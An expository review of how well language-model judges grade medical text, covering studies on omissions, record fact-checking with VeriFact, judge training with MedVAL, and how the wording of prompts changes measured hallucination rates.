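The table omits the checklist condition on HealthBench, where the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. HealthBench comes with clinicians' criteria but no scores for the answers, so DeLucia and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, decide which criteria each answer met, and treated its decisions as the clinicians' verdict. In the checklist condition, the judges did the same task with the same criteria and answers. Their high scores mostly reflect agreement among language models about whether an answer meets a criterion, and the researchers rightly excluded them from their conclusions.

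The contrast with MedExpert still suggests that the judges may mainly lack knowledge of what belongs on a checklist. They ticked off the items on the clinicians' list much as GPT-4.1 did, but their verdicts were no better than chance when they had to write the list themselves. GPT-5 Mini's own checklists led it to flag nearly every answer.

#### Same verdict, different reasons

A judge can correctly call an answer incomplete but identify the wrong omission. DeLucia and colleagues describe an answer to a question about lifting weights during pregnancy that both the clinician and the judge found incomplete. The clinician said the answer should have warned against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge noted the lack of advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that rule it out, such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The judge's points are sensible, but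 they are standard content for a leaflet on exercise in pregnancy, whereas the clinician had considered the physical risk of holding a barbell.

GPT-5 Mini compared the judge's and clinician's reasons in 8,725 cases where both had found an answer incomplete. The reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases, partly matched in 45.2%, and had nothing in common in the other 30.2%. The comparison was lenient, because a judge that named the clinician's omission along with ten others still counted as a full match. GPT-5 Mini was also one of the judges, and it had only a few hand-labelled examples to guide its comparison. The 24.6% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two clinicians name the same omission, which may also be low.

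The matching matters if anyone acts on the judge's reasons. A program that used those reasons to rewrite the weightlifting answer would add a paragraph on preeclampsia and leave out the danger of falling weights.

When a judge flagged an answer that clinicians considered complete, the reason was usually a gap that the clinicians thought inessential (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric). When it passed an answer that they considered incomplete, it had usually not detected the omission (49% to 77%). On the three-point scale, the few-shot prompt helped the judge look for omissions but not determine which ones mattered. Among the incomplete answers it passed, the share in which it had not detected the omission fell from 77% to 50%, but the share in which it detected the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points.

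### Accuracy and completeness in eye care

Judges look much better in the ophthalmology study by Bulla and colleagues, at least on accuracy. The researchers collected 400 questions from comments on YouTube videos about eye disease and had four models answer them. A jury of models graded the answers, with two open models voting and a third breaking ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a trainee then graded 640 of the answers, a sample with extra errors so that accurate and inaccurate answers were roughly balanced. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters.

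| Raters | Accuracy | Empathy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury and senior ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Jury and trainee | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Senior ophthalmologist and trainee | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The jury agreed with the senior specialist on accuracy more than the trainee did. One likely reason is that the jury compared each answer with a reference answer written by the same specialist who later graded the sample. The jury didn't need to know much about retinal detachment, because the specialist had already written down what a correct answer should contain.

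Completeness was harder to judge even with a reference answer, but the study defined it narrowly. An answer was complete if it addressed every explicit medical question in the comment, even if it left out a warning the patient needed. Bulla and colleagues think the raters disagreed about which parts of a rambling comment were questions and which were background. The low kappa is therefore only weak evidence that the jury lacked medical knowledge. It shows that agreement on accuracy is a poor guide to agreement on completeness, and that doctors also disagree about completeness.

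### Old diagnoses and new ones

In diagnosis coding, a model can know what a disease is and still misread its place in a patient's record. Hospitals code each patient's conditions using the International Classification of Diseases, for billing and statistics. Suppose a patient comes in with a broken wrist, has had high blood pressure for twenty years, recovered from breast cancer long ago, and catches pneumonia on the ward. All four conditions appear in the discharge summary, but the cancer should be coded as past history rather than as a current disease, and only the pneumonia began after admission.

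Li and colleagues, citing Dai and colleagues, report that LLM judges in coding studies confused chronic conditions with newly inferred diagnoses, mishandled past diagnoses and misinterpreted terms in their own instructions. As a result, the judges overrated the coding models.

A judge did well, however, at a simpler task that Dai and colleagues used to find out which of five open models would be best to train for coding. Each model described the conditions covered by the 50 most common codes, and a small judge model compared the descriptions in pairs. The model it ranked first won 69% of its comparisons on average and was also the best coder after training. The model it ranked last won 6% and was the worst. Five models are a small sample, and the worst was also by far the smallest, so it was easy to rank last. The judge could still apparently recognise a good description of hypertension,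 but deciding whether a given patient's hypertension is old or new requires reading the record as a clinician or trained coder would.

### Why passing an exam is not enough

Language models score well on medical licensing exams, but those exams don't test everything needed to grade medical text. An exam question gives the candidate the relevant findings, and the candidate has to draw a conclusion. The candidate doesn't have to notice that a finding is missing, judge whether its absence could hurt someone, or consider whether a frightened patient would misread the answer. A clinician checking a summary has to do all three unprompted. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, the best judges of omissions were barely better than chance on MedExpert. Lack of textbook knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, since the judge in the weightlifting case had that knowledge about preeclampsia.

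A judge may also fail to use a fact it can recall, as GPT-4 did with mathematics answers in the 2023 chatbot study. The same may happen with medical facts. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 as a judge of a medical database that includes the ages at which diseases begin. The researchers picked 50 diseases for which they knew the database was right and 50 for which it was wrong. The judge called 77% of the correct entries "supported", but also 47% of the wrong ones.

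A larger judge can still share knowledge gaps with the model it grades. *OpenMedEval*, a comparison of 172 open models on medical questions, used large models to classify the other models' mistakes. Their classifications matched those of two clinically trained reviewers in 87 of 100 cases. *OpenMedEval* still considers the method vulnerable, because a 70-billion-parameter model beat a 671-billion-parameter one in its tests.

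### Whether newer models close the gap

These findings may not apply to the best models today, which are far more capable than the older judges tested and perhaps know what a clinician would miss. Szymanski and colleagues used GPT-4, and the newest judge in the study of omissions was GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of a model from August 2025.

Some results with later models support this. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges built on GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from other models' answers, found a diagnosis's position in a list and decided whether a model had echoed a clinician's suggestion. An experienced clinician checked their output, and every judge had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96. These figures are excellent, but they show only that a newer judge can find what a text contains, which was never the main difficulty.

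Other results are less encouraging. GPT-5.2, a still newer model, had the lowest agreement rate in the review by Li and colleagues, at 66%. It had to decide whether a link between medical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong, which mostly tests knowledge of equivalent terms. Claude Opus 4.6, which did so much worse on altered medical concepts, is also recent. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports good results but cautions that such judges may be less reliable when a verdict depends on context or concerns safety.

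A better model would probably do better on omissions too, but it is hard to say by how much. GPT-5 Mini was the best of the three judges overall, yet with the five-point scale and no examples it beat Llama by only 0.01 on HealthBench and 0.06 on MedExpert. Part of the gap will remain with any model, because no judge can agree fully with two doctors who disagree with each other. The most direct test would be to run a current model on the 540 MedExpert answers, which would need no new work from clinicians because their lists of omissions are already public.

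## Supplying a judge with medical knowledge

A hospital can supplement a judge's medical knowledge by putting a correct answer in its instructions, giving it the patient's record, letting it search guidelines or drug lists, or training it on graded examples. Only training changes the model itself, since the other methods just add to the text it is given.

### A reference answer

A judge that can't answer a question is poorly equipped to grade other answers to it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning, not medicine. Six models each answered 200 of the questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 answers right or wrong. Five of the models then served as judges, which let the researchers compare each judge's grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on questions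 it had got wrong.

GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The figures below are Cohen's kappa for its agreement with the analysts.

| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the right answer and then compare the candidates with it. With a human-written reference, it only has to make the comparison, which GPT-4o did well even on questions it couldn't answer. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference helped when that answer was right, but otherwise the model graded the candidates against a wrong answer.

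A good reference can partly make up for a weaker model. When judges graded one answer at a time, the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. When they compared pairs of answers, GPT-4o did better, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

A language model can write the reference, as long as the reference is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judge was given human-written references and 0.61 when it was given GPT-4o answers that people had checked, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. This suggests that hospital clinicians could check drafted references instead of writing them, which should be quicker. Skipping the check would be risky. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for mathematics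 and reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent.

These results carry over best to medical questions with a settled answer, such as the maximum daily dose of a drug. Krumdick and colleagues left out open-ended questions because many different answers would be acceptable, and they dropped items on which the analysts reached no consensus. Writing a discharge summary is much more like the open-ended questions they excluded. Two good doctors will write different summaries of the same hospital stay, and a judge given one as the reference may mark down the other for including a true detail the reference lacks or for a different emphasis. Even with a specialist's reference answer for every question, the ophthalmology jury described earlier agreed with that specialist much less on completeness than on accuracy.

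A developer can instead try to correct a weak judge's scores statistically, by having clinicians grade a small sample and using their grades to adjust all the other scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### The patient's record

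Any acceptable summary should agree with the facts in the record, however its author wrote it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fact-checking system mentioned earlier compares a text with the record, one statement at a time.

One example in the VeriFact paper is a generated summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact first splits the summary into *propositions*, statements that are either true or false. These can be whole sentences or *atomic claims*, which a language model extracts so that each contains a single fact. One claim was that the man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact also splits every note in his record into facts and stores them in a searchable database, with the note's date and type and the kind of clinician who wrote it.

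For each proposition, VeriFact searches the database for facts with similar wording or meaning. In the best configurations, a second model then reorders the results by relevance, and the top 50 go to the judge, the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The judge chooses one of three labels:

- *Supported* means that the record fully backs the proposition.
- *Not supported* means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it.
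- *Not addressed* means that the record doesn't mention it.

Nursing notes in the man's record showed that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it soon afterwards, so the judge labelled the claim about septic shock "not supported". It gave the same label to the claim of a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the retrieved facts mentioned extensive heart problems but not that one. It found no mention of vomiting on arrival and labelled that claim "not addressed". The other 27 of the 30 claims (90%) were supported.

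#### How well it agreed with clinicians

The test used the records of 100 patients, each with two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by Llama. The accounts yielded 13,290 propositions, and three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each proposition. The majority label became the reference standard, and additional physicians settled the cases without a majority.

| Propositions from generated summaries | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the reference standard |
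|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's best figure, 92.7%, with the clinicians' best, 88.5%, and suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for atomic claims. VeriFact was also compared with the clinicians' majority vote, which removes much of the noise in individual labels, whereas the clinicians were compared with each other in pairs. When one clinician out of three dissents, two of the three pairs disagree but only one clinician departs from the majority, so departures from the majority are about half as common as disagreements between pairs. By that reckoning, a typical clinician matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of atomic claims. These estimates slightly favour the clinicians, because their own votes count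 towards the majority. VeriFact looks about as good as one clinician, which is still impressive for a system that runs on open, general-purpose models.

The clinicians also agreed mostly on claims that are true. Where at least one clinician chose "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Two-to-one splits alone would give 33%, so all three can rarely have called a claim unsupported. The reference standard is therefore weakest on unsupported claims, the errors a hospital most wants to catch.

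VeriFact did worse on the accounts written by clinicians, who knew things that the available notes didn't contain. Even with the two negative labels merged, agreement was about 79%. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop if a clinician edits a generated draft and adds something from a bedside conversation.

Researchers can test newer judges on the same propositions, which the team has released as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

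#### Where record checking fails

Splitting the text can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that scan can't assess. Models differ in how well they split text. In a comparison in *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes, Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact splits text with a later Llama 3 model.

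The search can also miss the one note that supports a true claim, and the claim then looks unsupported. The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's agreement more than any other setting. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the hardware could handle.

Even a perfect search can return mistakes from the record, and VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. If someone copied a wrong diagnosis from note to note before a colleague corrected it, the old notes can still support the same mistake in a new summary.

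Like any check of stated claims, VeriFact also misses omissions. The generated summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the clinicians' accounts. A summary could leave out half of what the next doctor needs and still have every claim supported, and deleting a doubtful sentence would improve its score.

### Guidelines, terminologies and drug lists

The record shows what care the patient received, but not whether that care was appropriate. If a note accurately reports that a patient went home on two drugs that should not be taken together, the record supports that statement. The judge can flag the problem only if it has information about the interaction, from its training or from an outside source.

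Li and colleagues describe one study that gave its judge the American Board of Internal Medicine's reference ranges for laboratory tests, so that the judge didn't have to rely on its training to identify abnormal values. *Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* combines the patient's record with a *knowledge graph*, a database of general medical facts and the relations between them. If a note mentions an antibiotic and the record lists only ceftriaxone, a graph of this kind can supply the fact that ceftriaxone is an antibiotic. A language model writes a database query from the claim's medical concepts and a description of how the database is organised, without ever receiving the record. A physician can then check the rows the query returns.

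A search for outside knowledge can return the wrong entry, especially when it starts from a patient's own words. The clearest figures come from *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026), which tested a program that interviews patients with depression and recommends an antidepressant. The program, which is not a judge, matches what the patient tells it to a list of standard medical concepts and passes on only the best match. The right concept came first 66% of the time and was among the top 20 candidates 80% of the time.

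Results depended heavily on how the simulated patients spoke. The right concept came first 82% of the time for patients who used precise medical terms, such as "20 mg of fluoxetine", but 48% of the time for those with limited health literacy, who might mention a morning pill for their nerves. A judge that looks up terms from a consultation transcript would have the same difficulty, since the patient speaks half of the transcript.

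An outdated source may do more harm than an irrelevant one. In an experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, agreement was about the same with a reference answer to an unrelated question (0.50) as with no reference (0.46), but it fell to 0.21 with a wrong answer to the question being judged. An old guideline resembles that wrong answer because it is on topic and the judge has little reason to doubt it. Suppose a hospital changes its rule on which patients with kidney disease may take metformin, but the judge still retrieves the old version. It will cite that version when it flags notes that follow the new rule and passes notes that break it.

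Putting a date on each passage may not solve this. VeriFact performed about equally well whether its facts came with dates or in order of relevance, and Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge made little use of information about time. It is probably safer to remove the old guideline from the database and to retest the judge whenever its sources change.

There is little direct evidence on how much outside sources improve a judge's verdicts. One note-grading study, which the next section describes, added retrieval and a new prompt at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the retrieval contributed.

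### Training a judge without a physician's label for every example

Few hospitals could pay physicians to grade thousands of texts for training a judge. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, propose a cheaper method called MedVAL. Anyone who asks a model to insert an error knows roughly how bad the error is meant to be, and MedVAL uses that knowledge in place of physicians' grades.

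The training material came from 500 inputs for each of four tasks, such as answering questions about medications and summarising chest X-ray findings. For each input there was a clean output, either from GPT-4o or from an existing expert reference. GPT-4o also wrote a second version with errors at one of four levels that physicians had defined:

| Level | Risk | What a clinician should do |
|---|---|---|
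| 0 | None | No review needed |
| 0.33 | Low | Review optional |
| 0.67 | Moderate | Review required |
| 1 | High | Rewrite required |

GPT-4o doesn't always insert the error it is asked for, so some examples are useless. To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o grade both versions as well, and computed a consistency score:

consistency = 1 − [c² + (p − d)² + (p − c − d)²] / 6

Here *d* is the level of error requested, *c* is the grade for the clean version and *p* is the grade for the altered one. The first two terms penalise grades that differ from the intended levels, and the last penalises a wrong gap between the two grades. Dividing by 6, the largest possible total, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Only examples scoring at least 0.9 went into the training set.

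If the researchers requested a moderate-risk error and GPT-4o graded both versions 0, the score is 0.85 and the filter discards the example. If GPT-4o graded the altered version 0.33, the score is 0.96 and the filter keeps it. The filter therefore removes large mismatches but keeps examples in which a single grade is one level off, even when that changes "review required" to "review optional" or the reverse. The new judge then learns to reproduce GPT-4o's grades, including those that are one level off.

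#### Results

Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs for the test. The outputs covered six tasks, including three that were absent from the training data, such as translating hospital summaries into Spanish. The researchers again asked for errors at random levels, so unsafe outputs were far more common than would be expected in a clinic. Levels 0.67 and 1 counted as unsafe. The F1 column below measures performance at choosing the correct level out of four.

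| Judge, before → after training | F1, four levels | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.128 → 0.429 | 8.6% → 91.9% | 96.0% → 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.259 → 0.465 | 67.0% → 78.8% | 65.1% → 78.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.428 → 0.527 | 85.8% → 83.9% | 64.3% → 75.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.474 → 0.540 | 78.4% → 84.8% | 80.7% → 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 → 0.587 | 83.5% → 79.2% | 86.1% → 90.6% |

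Every judge got better at choosing the risk level after training. The smallest model improved most because it had been almost useless before. In one example, the X-ray findings ruled out signs of pneumonia, but the generated summary included the phrase "suggestive of pneumonia". The physician graded this error as high risk. One judge rated it low risk before training and corrected its rating afterward.

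After training, however, GPT-4o and Qwen3 4B caught fewer unsafe outputs, though they also raised fewer false alarms. This may be worthwhile when comparing models, but it is a bad tradeoff for a safety check. The average doesn't show this drop in unsafe outputs caught, because F1 for separating safe from unsafe outputs rose from 66% to 83% across the five judges, mostly due to the smallest model.

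Aali and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades were statistically no worse than a single physician's, within a margin of 0.05 in F1, on the 90 outputs that several physicians had graded. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

Most of the benefit seems to come from using GPT-4o as the teacher. When Qwen3 4B learned from filtered examples that it had written and graded itself, its F1 rose only from 0.428 to 0.433, compared with 0.527 when GPT-4o was the teacher. A judge taught by GPT-4o will probably also miss what GPT-4o misses. The practical advantage is that a hospital can run a small model on its own computers.

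Unlike VeriFact, a MedVAL judge reads the whole input next to the output, so it may notice omissions. Missing claims made up 14% of the errors the physicians found, and fabricated claims made up 46%. But the judge's risk grade covers all errors together, so a good grade doesn't show that the judge caught missing claims.

### Whether medical models make better judges

MedVAL trains a model to grade. Other developers train models on medical text in general, hoping that a model that knows more medicine will also be better at judging it. The fairest test compares a medical model with a general one of the same size. Aali and colleagues included such a pair, Google's Gemma 3 27B and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, neither of which had MedVAL training. These are their F1 scores for the four risk levels:

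| Task | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medication questions | 0.398 | 0.462 |
| Summaries of patients' questions | 0.279 | 0.287 |
| Summaries of X-ray findings | 0.584 | 0.616 |
| Radiology conclusions in plain language | 0.442 | 0.451 |
| Hospital summaries in Spanish | 0.369 | 0.349 |
| Assessment and plan from a consultation | 0.552 | 0.603 |
| Overall | 0.459 | 0.482 |

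MedGemma was ahead on five of the six tasks, usually by a small margin. Its largest lead was on medication questions, where the input is a short question and the judge has to know the answer. In the other tasks, the judge can compare the output with a source text, so extra medical knowledge is less useful. This pattern is plausible, but a gap of 0.06 on 135 answers is weak evidence for it.

Training in grading made a bigger difference. After MedVAL training, Qwen3 4B scored 0.527 overall, well above the 0.480 scored by MedGemma, which is nearly seven times its size. The general model Llama 3.3 70B also scored 0.480.

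Other comparisons give even less reason to prefer a medical model. OpenBioLLM-70B was no better at finding omissions than Llama 3.3 of the same size, and in another study MedGemma showed a bias, which the section on testing covers. Li and colleagues describe judges adapted to biomedical text that still struggled with ambiguous terms and implied relations. A hospital should probably test a model labelled "medical" before relying on it as a judge.

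### When the concepts are altered

Shawon and colleagues also tested how well a judge notices small medical changes. GPT-4.1 played simulated patients, each with a profile of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the patient had expressed each concept accurately, as did a registered nurse and a psychology graduate.

Since the simulated patients were nearly always accurate, a judge that approved everything could have appeared reliable. The researchers therefore replaced 292 of the 1,786 concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension" or "prediabetes" for "diabetes". They found the replacements by searching standard medical terminologies, and excluded terms that were just broader or narrower than the original.

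| Cohen's kappa | All 1,786 concepts | The 292 altered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human verdict | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| The two people | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The fall from 0.78 to 0.24 may not reflect a gap in the judge's medical knowledge, because the two people's agreement fell almost as far. Kappa also exaggerates the drop, because the judge and both people probably considered most of the altered concepts inaccurate. On the altered concepts, the judge's overall F1 against the human verdict was 0.77, about the same as the 0.76 between the two people.

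More medical knowledge might not have helped much here. The correct concept was already in the patient's profile, and a model like Claude Opus 4.6 surely knows the difference between diabetes and prediabetes. The hard part was deciding which of the two a patient meant by a vague remark about blood sugar. Shawon and colleagues conclude that such substitutions could also go unnoticed in live use, where nobody has planted them or is looking for them.

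### How often anyone does this

Of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, only 6 gave the judge retrieved material and only 10 trained it further. The retrieval count excludes studies that gave the material only to the model being graded. In nearly all the remaining studies, the judge had just its own knowledge and whatever the researchers wrote in the prompt.

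## Writing the judge's instructions

Even a judge with extensive medical knowledge needs instructions that define what counts as a mistake. Changing those instructions can change the measured error rate several-fold on the same notes. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the Augnito study behind the ulcer example, the judge marked an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated under one set of instructions and 9.1% under another. Human annotators put the figure at 10.4%. The prompt in effect defines correctness, so readers need to see it to know what a reported hallucination rate of 9% means.

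### Two definitions of a hallucination

Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultations in specialties such as cardiology, dermatology and family medicine. The first prompt from the ulcer example, the literal one, cast the judge as a "medical fact checker". The second, which allows inference, cast it as a "clinical documentation expert". Behind the second prompt is a sorting of claims into five tiers, one of them in two parts:

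| Tier | In the consultation | In the note | Literal prompt | Inference-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Nausea, no vomiting | Nausea without emesis | Hallucinated | Supported |
| 2b. Brand and generic names | Zestril | Lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain, takes antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Hallucinated | Supported |
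| 4. Overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Denies alcohol | An alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The boundary between tiers 3 and 4 is the difficult one, and the study's example for tier 4 doesn't help much. If the patient said there was no family history, a note that records one contradicts the patient and belongs in tier 5. A better example of overreach would be a note that records a family history of diabetes when nobody had discussed the family.

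The second prompt also gives the judge a procedure for each claim:

1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts under all four SOAP headings for the same thing in any wording.
3. If it is there, mark the claim as supported and stop.
4. If not, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a medical term for something the patient described. If so, mark it as supported and stop.
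5. Otherwise mark it as hallucinated and give the reason.

This order favours the note, because a doubtful claim gets two chances to pass before the judge may fail it. To keep the judge from passing everything, Vachhani and colleagues added fixed conditions under which it must call a claim hallucinated:

- a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the facts
- a diagnosis that nobody stated and the symptoms don't suggest
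- a procedure or test that nobody mentioned
- any detail that contradicts a stated fact

### One consultation, claim by claim

The study includes the ulcer patient's whole consultation and the note the model wrote from it, so anyone can try applying the rules to both.

The patient takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril, for high blood pressure, and the note lists lisinopril. Under the literal prompt, the judge fails the claim because nobody said "lisinopril", and a clinician would be very unlikely to agree. The second prompt has a rule, labelled non-negotiable, that brand and generic names are always equivalent.

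Peptic ulcer disease is a reasonable inference, and the physician's decision to test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, supports it. But the note lists it without "likely" or "possible", and that certainty isn't justified, because the physician told the patient only that they would have to do some tests. The next doctor to open the chart may take the ulcer as established. Neither prompt, as the study describes them, has a rule about certainty.

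The note's plan is to treat any *H. pylori* infection without penicillin. The physician never said to avoid penicillin, but the patient had reported a rash from it, and the standard treatment includes a drug in the penicillin family. To connect these facts, the judge has to compare the Plan with the Subjective section. The first version of the judge had no instruction to do this.

With both prompts, the judge rejects the claim that the patient has a family history of colorectal cancer, which has no basis in the consultation, and the claim that the patient is allergic to sulfonamides, when the allergy is to penicillin. The study cites these rejections as evidence that the judge still catches real fabrications with the second prompt. But neither claim is in the printed note, which correctly records a family history of ulcers and the penicillin allergy. The researchers may have planted the claims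 or taken them from another version of the note.

The printed note does contain something that nobody said, and the study doesn't discuss it. The patient smoked for about fifteen years and quit ten years ago. The note has "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack of cigarettes a day for one year, so the figure depends on how much a person smoked as well as for how long:

pack-years = packs per day × years of smoking

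Nobody in the transcript asked how much the patient smoked. Fifteen years of smoking is 7.5 pack-years at half a pack a day and 30 at two packs a day. The note's phrase adds a quantity to "fifteen years", though it reads like a translation into medical language, such as "emesis" for "vomiting". The difference can affect care because the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2021 recommendation on lung cancer screening starts at 20 pack-years, for people aged 50 to 80 who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The note also gives the patient's age as 54, which isn't in the transcript.

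A judge following the five steps could easily accept the pack-years as a medical term for a stated fact. The fixed conditions might prevent this, but they mention doses, frequencies and durations, which a judge could read as applying only to treatment. The right verdict is surely "hallucinated", but the rules as written don't guarantee it.

Other claims in the note expose gaps in the rules. The prompt allows the standard phrase "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal. The study passes the phrase on that ground, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also suggests an upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, if symptoms persist. Step 4 would pass this suggestion because it is sensible standard care, but the fixed conditions would fail it because nobody mentioned the procedure. When two rules conflict like this, the prompt's author may never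 find out which one the model applied.

### What the averages leave open

The second prompt's 9.1% is close to the annotators' 10.4%, and Vachhani and colleagues take this as near parity with human judgment. But two raters can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same claims. Suppose the notes contained 1,000 claims in all, of which the annotators flagged 104 and the judge 91. These are the two extremes:

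| | All of the judge's 91 are among the 104 | None of them is |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98.7% | 80.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.93 | −0.11 |
| Annotators' hallucinations that the judge caught | 88% | 0% |

The truth is probably much nearer the first column, because many of the examples are plain, but the study doesn't report the level of agreement on individual claims. Even when judges and clinicians agree on a verdict, their reasons can differ, as DeLucia and colleagues found when they compared the two groups' reasons for calling an answer incomplete.

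The cause of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% is also unclear. Along with the new definition, the second judge received the step-by-step procedure, the instruction to look across sections, and entries retrieved from disease codes, lists of drug names and SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. A run with the new prompt and no retrieval would have separated the effect of retrieval from that of the prompt. The examples suggest that the definition caused most of the fall, since a modern model should know that emesis means vomiting without looking it up.

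The study does not name the judge model or give the number of annotators, and its acknowledgments mention one physician who checked the notes. It attributes the remaining 1.3-point gap to normal variation between annotators but gives no figure for that variation. It does not mention using separate notes to develop the second prompt, whose rules closely address the first prompt's false alarms, so the test may have been easier than one on new notes. Augnito sells documentation software, so it benefits from a definition under which generated notes have a quarter as many hallucinations.

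Even so, the literal prompt was flawed. A judge that rejects "nausea without emesis" is wrong by any clinical standard, and it is implausible that a third of all claims were fabricated. The study gives good reason to think the first definition was too strict, but much weaker reason to think the second is right.

A written definition also has no effect if the model does not apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench while leaving the answers unchanged. The judge, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B), reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Even a perfect judge would not reverse every verdict, because an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". Still, 16.8% is very low, and it suggests that a small judge may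 grade the answer as a whole, whatever the criterion. A team can easily test its own judge this way by reversing a few criteria by hand.

### How much to describe

Most prompts ask for a score, and whoever writes the prompt has to decide how much to explain what each score means. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) tested this on Russian hospital records in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*. Six models each summarised the records of 30 patients for a radiologist about to read an abdominal scan, producing 180 summaries. Eighteen radiologists graded the summaries in groups of three, with each group agreeing on a score, and six open models graded them as judges.

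The judges received three versions of the prompt. The first contained only an instruction to score the summary, for instance on how well it matched the request. The second also described the lowest and highest scores, and the third described every point on the scale. The table shows the overall agreement with the radiologists, measured by Kendall's coefficient of concordance.

| Judge | No description | Lowest and highest scores | Every score |
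|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| T-Pro 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is. They seem to compare two raters, the judge and the radiologists' agreed score, and with two raters this coefficient is 0.5 when their rankings are unrelated. The best figure, 0.66, corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.32.

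Describing the two ends of the scale made almost no difference, and describing every score was never the best choice overall. Borisov and colleagues suspect that a judge given a long description checks for every element in it and lowers the score when one is missing. Scores were lower with the longest prompts, which fits this explanation. The descriptions may also have been too similar. On the study's seven-point version, a 4 has the "main elements present but with omissions" and a 5 has "nearly all key elements", and many summaries would fit both.

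The length of the scale can affect the verdict too. The Mistral judge graded the completeness of one summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and then 4 out of 10, while listing the same shortcomings each time. No length was clearly best.

The judges marked hallucinations as present or absent, and extra description helped three judges and hurt the other three. A hallucination was defined literally, as any information that wasn't in the record. One judge applied this definition to a summary that called a squamous-cell lung tumour "non-small-cell lung cancer", objecting that the record didn't confirm it, although squamous-cell lung tumours are a type of non-small-cell lung cancer. The judge found nothing wrong with another summary that said a heavy smoker also abused alcohol, which the record never mentioned.

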